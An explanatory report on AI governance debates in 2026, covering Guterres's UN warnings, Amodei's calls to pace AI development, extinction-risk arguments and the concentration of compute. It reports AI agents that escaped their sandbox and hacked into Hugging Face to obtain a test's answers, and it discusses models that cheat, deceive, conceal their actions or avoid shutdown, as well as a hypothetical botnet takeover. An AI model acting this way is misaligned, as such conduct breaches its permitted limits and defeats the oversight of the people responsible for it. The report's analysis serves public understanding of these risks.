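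People who accept all seven steps differ on timing. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems, thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years and might permanently disempower humanity. It has ranked this risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but concedes that the incidents so far have not done significant damage.

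Others estimate the chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe, a figure known in the field as their "p(doom)". Scribner reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that questions about p(doom) multiplied after a warning from Anthropic in early September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

Informed people can reach very different estimates. Suppose that two researchers agree on the first four steps. One gives each of the last three an 80% chance, assuming that the steps before it have happened, for a combined probability of 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%. The other gives each of them 20%, for a combined probability of 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. Both have seen the same evidence, and there are no past cases from which to judge who is better calibrated. Policymakers should therefore treat such figures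 as judgements, not measurements. Even 0.8% would be high for a risk of extinction, though, which is the main reason that people who doubt the forecast may still support precautions.

### The case against

The simplest objection is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. Bengio raised this suspicion when he briefed the Security Council on 23 September. He replied that the behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it, according to Stanciuc. This is a good answer about the incidents, although the limits of the outside investigation alarmed Jackson and Ford. It is weaker on extinction, which no outside expert can validate in the same way. Bengio also told the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent", which goes beyond what his own Panel had written two days earlier.

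Some researchers think the idea of AI turning against people rests on confusing intelligence with the urge to dominate. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argued this in a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Humans and other animals have a survival instinct because evolution favoured those that had one. AI did not evolve that way, so a very intelligent system need not want to survive or to rule anyone.

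The usual reply is that an AI system doesn't need such an instinct. More access and resources make almost any goal easier to reach, and a system can reach almost no goal once someone has switched it off. An agent might therefore seek access or avoid shutdown just to finish its task. The Hugging Face agents fit the claim about access well. They had no apparent urge to dominate, and broke into a company because it had the answers to a test. These events give much less support to the claim about shutdown.

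Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer probably the best argument against the later steps. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has over the world. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI system would have to work reliably on small tasks before anyone trusted it with a power grid, and any dangerous behaviour would probably show up along the way. Meanwhile, people can limit its access, monitor it and keep audit records, as they already do with unreliable software and untrustworthy employees.

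The incidents support both sides in part. The slow pace at which organisations adopt AI offered Hugging Face no protection, because OpenAI's agents hacked in without anyone there deciding to trust them. But ordinary defences did work in the end: Hugging Face caught the intruder, and little was taken. The main disagreement is whether such defences would still work against far more capable agents, or at a hospital with two people in its IT department.

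Other critics object to the language. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that words like "misaligned" and "rogue" hide how such systems function. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. The critics warn that if these officials focus on the model's behaviour and neglect the test's design and managers' decisions, they risk making OpenAI's defence for it.

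The critics are right that OpenAI chose the sandbox, the monitoring and the training. Those choices bear on who is to blame, but they don't settle how dangerous the technology is. Guterres could accept the critics' point without changing much of his argument, since he said in his speech that the danger was "technology without accountability".

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. Franzen is a journalist, but many researchers share this priority. It relies on fewer forecasts, because governments and criminals already want to do these things and would not need an AI with goals of its own. Some remedies, such as securing models and testing them for hacking ability, address both misuse and loss of control. But people who fear loss of control may want to limit AI development to a few closely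 supervised developers, which people who fear oppression may see as the most dangerous arrangement.

New evidence could do the most to resolve the dispute over whether the incidents came mainly from careless security or from the way developers train AI. Saxe said that better planning could have limited the breach, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup. He also expected people to look back on the breach as a turning point for AI safety. If security was the main cause, escapes should become rare once developers fix their sandboxes, even as their models improve, but if training was the main cause, better models should keep finding new ways out. A long period without reported escapes would be good news if the problem was security. It would be harder to interpret if the problem was training, because the Scientific Panel found that greater capability can also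 help misaligned systems conceal what they do.

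## What had AI developers warned of?

Guterres told the General Assembly that AI developers were warning about the technology, but reporters who covered the speech did not quote him naming any. On 16 September, according to Xinhua, he had said that "a growing number of those building it" warned that development was outpacing people's understanding of the risks, and added: "Some call for a pause. Many call for guardrails." Four days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had publicly agreed. Guterres almost certainly had them in mind, and perhaps also the 1,171 employees of AI companies who had signed a statement in July.

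His summary leaves out what Amodei and Altman were asking for. Developers who pause stop training more capable models, at least for a while, whereas those who slow down keep improving their models more gradually. Guardrails such as mandatory testing need not slow development, because a company can release a model as soon as it passes. Amodei wanted guardrails and a slower pace, and said he was not asking anyone to halt.

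### The calls of June and July

The Irish Times (2026) reported that in early June, Anthropic said frontier developers should set up a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. In this process, known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. As a sign that it was getting closer, Anthropic said its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May. Writing code is only part of AI research, though, and people may still decide what the code should do.

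Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, likened his position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz. Anthropic said a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier in multiple countries, in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations.

Amodei's proposals that summer were mostly safeguards. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to a wise but very slow tree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, and that he supported export controls on chips and testing before release. On 27 July he called for "mandatory safety testing" and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that were helping China develop powerful models that anyone can download, according to Axios'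 *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of AI research. Its signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google.

The signatories asked for tools to slow AI if needed, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) described the request correctly. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), a CNN story, presented it as an appeal to slow down now. Some signatories did want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted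 laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

AI developers were divided. On the day the statement came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A few days later, Axios described Altman as trying to take both sides.

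### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, including at Anthropic. The other was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do together.

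Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than that of the Hugging Face break-in, which did little economic damage. His warning is more useful than most about AI because it covers a specific period, March to September 2027.

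He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei said that they would need government support because some of this is legally difficult. He presumably meant competition law, which generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.
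3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, letting others watch it, whatever its rivals did. That step does not slow anything down by itself. The steps that would limit speed depended on other companies and governments, so as of 12 September Anthropic had not promised to go slower.

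Amodei argued for slowing down to give researchers more time to study dangerous behaviour in AI models. He thought a pause had made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Current models can cheat and deceive, so researchers can study these problems directly. In his view, even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is reasonable, but it works only if companies use the time for safety research.

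Altman wrote on X that "we need to pace the frontier" and that this had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also agreed. Such agreement can mean little, since Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and launched xAI a few months later.

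### The appeal to Washington and Beijing

Amodei and Altman both wanted the United States and China to talk, but they put it very differently. The day before Amodei's essay, Altman told *Fortune* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

Amodei attached conditions to his version, asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to The Next Web's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

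The two parts of Amodei's position are consistent from an American point of view, because chip controls protect the US lead, and if that lead is long, American companies can slow down without falling behind. To Beijing, the same plan means accepting second place and then agreeing to rules that keep China there. Chinese leaders could still want a deal if they were worried enough about losing control of AI, but the chip controls make one harder for them to accept.

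On 14 September, Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering".

### Why their word might count

Developers work with models months before release, watch them during training and are usually the first to know when something has gone wrong. Amodei, for example, wrote that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, which Guterres's staff could not have observed.

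This advantage is much larger when developers describe current models than when they predict what later ones will do. A developer who has watched a model cheat on a test can reliably report the cheating, but has no inside information about whether a later model could seize control of the internet. Even developers' knowledge of current models is limited. Amodei acknowledged that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, according to Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*.

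The other reason to listen is that people rarely say things that hurt their own interests unless they believe them. American courts apply this idea to second-hand statements, which they normally exclude as evidence. They may admit one if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

Some of what developers said passes this test. Amodei admitted that incidents similar to OpenAI's had happened at Anthropic, which was unlikely to help the company as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Quitting a well-paid job is also better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement, and an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns days before the essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

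The call to slow down is a weaker case, because it was not clearly against Anthropic's interests. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead and may also save money. A company that slowed down alone, however, would lose a good deal.

Employees of competing companies signed the July statement, so it is hard to explain as marketing for any one company. They may still have had a common interest in making their industry look both powerful and responsible. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints that followed, including virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

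### Why it might not

Bengio answered the charge that the warnings were marketing by saying that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. His answer addresses whether the danger is invented, but not whether the developers' proposed remedies are good or whether the developers would follow them even when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

Karpf (2026), the most careful sceptic on those questions, thinks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Karpf also argues that all the essay's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

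Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is especially good. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks let supervisors in because governments require it and can punish a refusal. Evaluators at Anthropic would do much the same work as its staff. If they earned a fraction of the pay, many would eventually apply for jobs there, and if the company's own funders paid them comparable salaries, they would not be very independent. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

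Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because the essay called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators. A government that did so could also set the evaluators' pay and protect them from dismissal, which would answer much of the objection.

Another suspicion is that large companies want regulation because small ones can't afford it. Hiring a compliance team costs a company with billions in revenue very little, but might ruin a start-up. Amodei replies that the laws he points to, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, tie their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Lawfare. Start-ups dispute that these thresholds spare them the extra burden. Chip controls are probably a clearer case of self-interest, since they directly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

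Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. According to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced that commitment in February 2026 with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Seven months later its chief executive told the industry to slow down. He may simply have changed his mind over the summer, as he said. But a company that has withdrawn one promise to stop can't expect people to rely on the next one, which supports Guterres's view that voluntary pauses are not enough.

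ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted that Altman and Amodei, who were about to brief the council, had both called for a slowdown while still advancing their own technology.

### Could the companies slow down by themselves?

Bengio told the Security Council on 23 September that the race "is not a law of nature" but the result of choices by the companies. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, as Stanciuc reported. Altman and Amodei also spoke at the meeting.

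The companies usually defend themselves by saying they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A company that slows down can't make its rivals slow down too.

Whether this excuses a company depends on how much danger it thinks it is adding. Suppose a company earns an extra $30 billion by racing, whatever its rivals do, and its racing adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile only if the company puts the cost of the catastrophe below $750 billion ($30 billion ÷ 0.04). That equals 75,000 deaths at $10 million per life, which is roughly what US regulators use to judge safety rules. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a company that believed these numbers and cared about other people should slow down even if nobody else does.

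A company that believes AI could cause extinction and keeps racing must therefore think that it adds almost nothing to the danger by racing, or even reduces it. Amodei holds something like this view. He argues that a careful company at the front can influence others to adopt safer practices, and that less careful developers or authoritarian governments would take its place if it dropped out.

This is the real disagreement between Amodei and Bengio. Amodei's argument is plausible for one small company among many. It gets weaker as the company approaches the lead, because a leader sets the speed that the others have to match. It is weakest if the leading companies all use it, since each cites the others as its reason for continuing. Bengio is right that they have a choice, but he makes it sound easier than it is. A company that slowed alone would certainly lose money and staff in return for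 a safety benefit that nobody can measure.

### Amodei's November essay

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first three are guardrails that need not slow anyone down, but the last two would slow development.

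A legal speed limit is a more serious offer than the September essay's appeal for coordination because it would bind Anthropic along with its rivals. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though Anthropic itself would make that judgement.

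## Does power over AI rest on data, compute and algorithms?

If a few companies can decide how fast AI advances, they have a kind of power that most governments lack. Guterres said that very few hold this new power, which he traced to data, compute and algorithms. He contrasted it with the older kind, based on territory, industry and finance. He was right about compute, but the case for data and algorithms is much weaker, mainly because both are easy to copy.

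Guterres's list varied. In Geneva on 6 July he named computing power, data and talent, according to the United Nations. Later that month he named computing power, technical expertise and investment, according to Global Issues' *Guterres: AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026). Only computing power is on all three lists.

### What the three inputs do

Training a language model means setting its parameters, the numbers also called weights. Developers have the model predict the next word in a text, compare the prediction with the real word, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. They do this trillions of times. The text is the data, and the algorithms are the method, such as how the parameters fit together and how far to adjust them. Compute is the machinery that does the arithmetic.

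As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That required 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, training took roughly 70 days. A university with the same data and algorithms but only 1,000 of these chips would have needed three years, and its model would have been obsolete by then.

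Anyone who has a dataset can copy it almost for free, and the owner still has it. Owners can keep data on their own servers or sue over copyright. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Developers also struggle to protect their models' answers. A rival can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had done this to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

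Algorithms are ideas, so they spread even more easily. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The leading companies now keep their best methods secret, but their researchers often change jobs. Many of them work in California, which doesn't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Unlike data and algorithms, compute is physical. A chip can be in only one place, factories can make only a limited number, and governments can stop shipments at the border. Governments can also count chips, so proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement often start with them.

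### How concentrated is each input?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese operators disclose little. China's true share could therefore be noticeably different, but the gap is large enough that the United States would still lead even if the estimates were off by a lot.

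University of Oxford researchers, whose figures *The New York Times* published in June 2025, found that only 32 countries had large data centres specialised for AI. About 160 UN members had none. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the AI data centres that other organisations could rent. The researchers looked at commercial cloud services, so they may have missed some government and university machines. A company in a country without an AI data centre can rent one abroad, but it pays in foreign currency and depends on a foreign company and government to keep the service running.

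Chip supply is even more concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips, and also those of its main American rivals. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the fast memory that these chips need. A stoppage at TSMC or ASML would probably cause more disruption than one at any other firm, though neither company builds AI models.

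Data is much less concentrated. Anyone can download FineWeb, Hugging Face's cleaned collection of web text, for free. It contains about 15 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Companies also have valuable data that outsiders can't get, especially records of how people use their products. Guterres said in July that AI had reached a billion people in two years. The companies that serve those people learn which questions their models get wrong. This gives them an advantage, but no published figure measures its size.

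Data is unequal across languages, though. English accounts for more than two fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, the public archive from which FineWeb comes. Hausa, which tens of millions of West Africans speak, accounts for well under 0.1%. This is because people have put very little Hausa text online, not because anyone is hoarding it, and somebody has to pay to collect more. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), written by Guterres's staff, similarly describes the difficulty many countries have in gathering data in their own languages.

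Control of algorithms is hard to measure because the best ones are secret, so researchers usually count models instead. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that American institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three, and that nearly 90% of notable models came from companies. A smaller group develops frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and a few Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. But these counts may only show who has the most chips. If better algorithms were the main obstacle to building such models, clever researchers in many more countries should have been able to catch up.

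### Cheap and open models

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best American ones of the time. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. The whole project cost far more, because that figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Still, DeepSeek had to use chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules, and it partly made up for this with better methods, which it then published.

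V3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. Running it takes a server with about eight high-end chips, which a ministry or a large university can afford. Once they have the file, nobody can cut off their access, although the developer can withhold the next version.

Using AI has also become much cheaper. According to the AI Index, the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

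These trends weaken Guterres's claim less than they seem to, because the most capable models keep improving. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a latecomer needs about an eighth of the compute to match a two-year-old model. Over the same period, by another Epoch AI estimate, leading developers increased their training compute four- to fivefold each year, or 16- to 25-fold in two years. Countries without much compute can therefore have capable AI, but usually not the most capable.

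How much it matters to have the latest model depends on the use. A clinic can translate leaflets well enough with last year's model, but a bank that relies on that model to defend itself against hackers may be vulnerable if the hackers have this year's.

### Energy, money and people

Guterres left energy out of his September list, though he had raised it in London in June. He said then that data centres could use more power by 2030 than all but five countries, according to The Standard's *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs*. That is plausible, since the International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption at the time. Both figures include data centres not used for AI.

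He also left out capital. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside. Only a handful of governments could match that spending, and their voters would probably object.

Skilled people are scarce too, as Guterres recognised in July. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies don't pay that much for knowledge that is freely available. Talent may belong on the list more than algorithms do, because the most valuable methods are largely known only to a few thousand researchers.

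The contrast between old and new power therefore seems overstated. Data centres need land and electricity, which come with territory. Chips need some of the most complicated factories ever built, and both the data centres and the factories need financing. Countries that were strong in territory, industry and finance had a large head start in AI, which helps explain why the two leaders are the world's two largest economies.

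Having some of these inputs doesn't make up for lacking others. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and energy, and in 2025 it announced one of the world's largest AI campuses. It still needed permission from the US government to import the chips.

### Have governments lost power to companies?

Guterres said that power was shifting from governments to only "a handful" of companies, whose reach extended across politics, economies and information flows (Louis, 2026, *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*). He returned to the point at the Security Council in November, saying that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", according to Xinhua.

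Computing provides good evidence for this. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities used to own the machines scientists used for their most demanding work, but now a health ministry or physics department that wants the best AI has to rent it.

But governments can overrule the companies that control computing hardware, even Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. That summer Washington agreed to let the sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged Chinese companies that wanted the chip from buying it.

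China has similar leverage over materials. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs, and it tightened export controls on them in 2025. The European Union has few frontier developers of its own, but it can fine foreign developers or keep them out of its market of about 450 million people.

Guterres's claim is true of most governments but doubtful for the strongest ones. Zambia can't stop a shipment of Nvidia chips to anyone, and an AI company could ignore its rules with few consequences. The United States can do a great deal to the companies on its territory, and leaving them alone is largely a political decision that a later government could reverse. An international agreement would therefore need the support of Washington and Beijing even if companies own nearly all the chips.

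His examples of people handing power to machines were AI agents "going rogue" and autonomous weapons. Power handed to a machine is normally easier to take back than power lost to a company. A manager who lets an agent approve invoices can normally take the job away again, but a government that loses a factory to a company may never get it back. The exceptions are when nobody notices what the agent is doing, or when an organisation depends on it so heavily that switching it off would be ruinous. Figures on data, compute and algorithms are of very little use for estimating how common these exceptions are.

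### A Global Fund for AI

At the general debate, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, with equitable access among the main concerns (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). In July the UN had warned that AI's rapid but uneven spread could widen the gap between countries (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026). With a third of humanity still offline, Guterres said the digital divide must not "harden into an AI divide" (L'Orient Today, *UN chief urges global AI governance*).

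His main remedy was a Global Fund for AI. An advisory body he had appointed proposed the fund in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact that month without creating the fund. They instead asked Guterres for voluntary financing options that took the proposal into account, as set out in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

He replied with the financing report of July 2025, which sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries, labelled "AI nascent", have unreliable electricity and internet, few experts and usually no national AI plan. Tier 1 countries have a few AI professionals, some basic computing at a university or ministry, and trial projects in areas such as health or farming. Tier 4 countries build frontier models. The fund would mostly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 by paying for skills, data, computing and the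 adaptation of existing models. As of 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

The United Nations report suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to help a first group of countries over two to four years. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to the United Nations. That is true of Amazon, Apple and Alphabet, which each took in more than $400 billion in their 2025 financial years. The $3 billion is also less than two days' worth of the $650 billion that the four big spenders planned to spend in 2026.

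Raising the money is the main difficulty. Contributions would be voluntary and come mostly from governments and foundations. Many governments are cutting aid, including the United States, usually the largest donor to such funds. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of these transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower one.

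The report's model for this is a charge on airline tickets, which has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health organisation, since 2006. That took almost two decades and is still less than Guterres wants for his first few years. In France, where the scheme began, passengers must pay the charge. A donation that a company can cancel after a bad quarter is a much less reliable source of income.

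According to the report, most of the fund's first recipients are likely to be among the 92 states classed as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. Even if the fund reached $3 billion, an equal split among these states would give each about $33 million. A country that spent a third of that on hardware, at around $50,000 per installed chip, could buy about 220 chips. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 on them would take 14 years, but adapting an open-weight model to local languages would be quite feasible and is closer to the fund's purpose.

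Xinhua reported that participants at the Bridgetown summit in November proposed that countries share regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used for most AI work. Fifteen countries with 220 chips each would have 3,300 together, enough to train the same model in about 11 months. They would have to agree on where to put the machines and who uses them first, and the host country could cut the others off.

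Even a successful fund would barely reduce the concentration of power at the frontier of AI. Much of the hardware budget would go to Nvidia, and much of the rest of the computing budget would go to American or Chinese cloud companies. Guterres acknowledged that the businesses building AI would benefit. The stronger case for the fund is that it would pay for people who can judge whether a foreign system works in their country and tell their government when to refuse it.

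The fund was still a proposal in late November 2026. In July, Guterres had said he would soon present recommendations for it and urge the General Assembly to establish it, but on 23 November he still described it as something he had proposed, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). A cheaper project, a UN-supported network of centres that train people and share expertise on AI, had made more progress, growing from just over 20 nominated centres in July to 27.

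Two days later, Zambia abstained from a UN committee vote on a draft AI governance resolution. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports Zambia's complaint that nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. Their participation would cost a tiny fraction of $3 billion.

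## How did his position on AI develop from 2017 to 2026?

One of Guterres's earliest worries about AI was that poorer countries would be left out. He raised it in June 2017, five months after taking office, in *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (Guterres, 2017), along with concerns about jobs, privacy and cybersecurity. Over the next nine years, he kept that worry and added much larger ones.

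In his September 2026 address, Guterres said he had warned almost a decade earlier that AI could disrupt labour markets, global security and societies, as Moyo reported. He did give that warning, but it was very brief and did not concern AI escaping human control.

### The warning of 2017

Guterres organised his first address to the general debate, on 19 September 2017, around seven "threats and tests" (*Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly*, Guterres, 2017). The first was nuclear weapons. The sixth was the dark side of innovation, where he spent two sentences on AI, between the dark web and genetic engineering. He said, in French, that AI could spectacularly improve development and living conditions, but could also dramatically affect labour markets, global society and the social fabric.

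When Guterres quoted this passage in Geneva in July 2026, his English version had "global security" where the French had "société mondiale", or global society. He was probably reading from an English text of the 2017 speech, not rewording it himself, but the English wording makes the old warning sound closer to the new one. Neither version mentions autonomous weapons or AI that people cannot stop.

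He then switched to Spanish to say what should be done. He said that governments and international organisations were not prepared and that traditional forms of regulation no longer worked. He wanted a new generation of strategic thinking, ethics and regulation, and he offered the UN as a forum where governments, companies, academics and civil society could discuss it. He was therefore already asking for regulation in 2017, but he was as concerned with cyberwarfare and gene editing as with AI, and he did not say what the rules should be.

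This was a reasonable position at the time. The best-known AI system of 2017 played the board game Go. Google researchers published the transformer five days after his June message, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Some researchers and philosophers were already writing about losing control of AI, but few politicians were. Guterres has said that only two other leaders mentioned AI in the 2017 general debate. In 2026, about two thirds of the speakers did.

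The UN was still working out its approach to AI. In October 2017 it held a meeting on AI and other fast-moving technologies and invited a lifelike robot called Sophia to take part, according to the United Nations' *The Future of Everything*.

### Technology as one of two great challenges

A year later, Guterres raised technology from sixth place out of seven to one of two "epochal challenges", alongside climate change. Technology has never taken up a larger share of his yearly address. But much of his concern in the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2018) was about the internet rather than AI, including cybercrime, criminals on the dark web, and social media feeds that assure people that their own side is right. That was the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their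 consent.

He went further on jobs than he would in later years. He expected retraining on a scale nobody had imagined, and said governments might have to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He discussed AI by name mostly in connection with weapons, and called machines that could decide to kill people "morally repugnant".

In his 2018 address, Guterres used the words "existential" and "runaway" to describe climate change rather than AI. He saw technology as helpful in addressing it because clean energy was getting cheaper.

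His remedies that year were modest. The *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018) is an internal plan, and Guterres insisted that it was "not a new mandate", meaning that he claimed no authority beyond what member states had given him. He promised to train UN staff, speak more about the risks and benefits of new technologies, and help governments that asked. He also admitted that many companies and some governments did not see the UN as an obvious partner on technology. He cited existing UN work such as a test corridor for humanitarian drones in Malawi and an app that let Zambian farmers find buyers for surplus crops.

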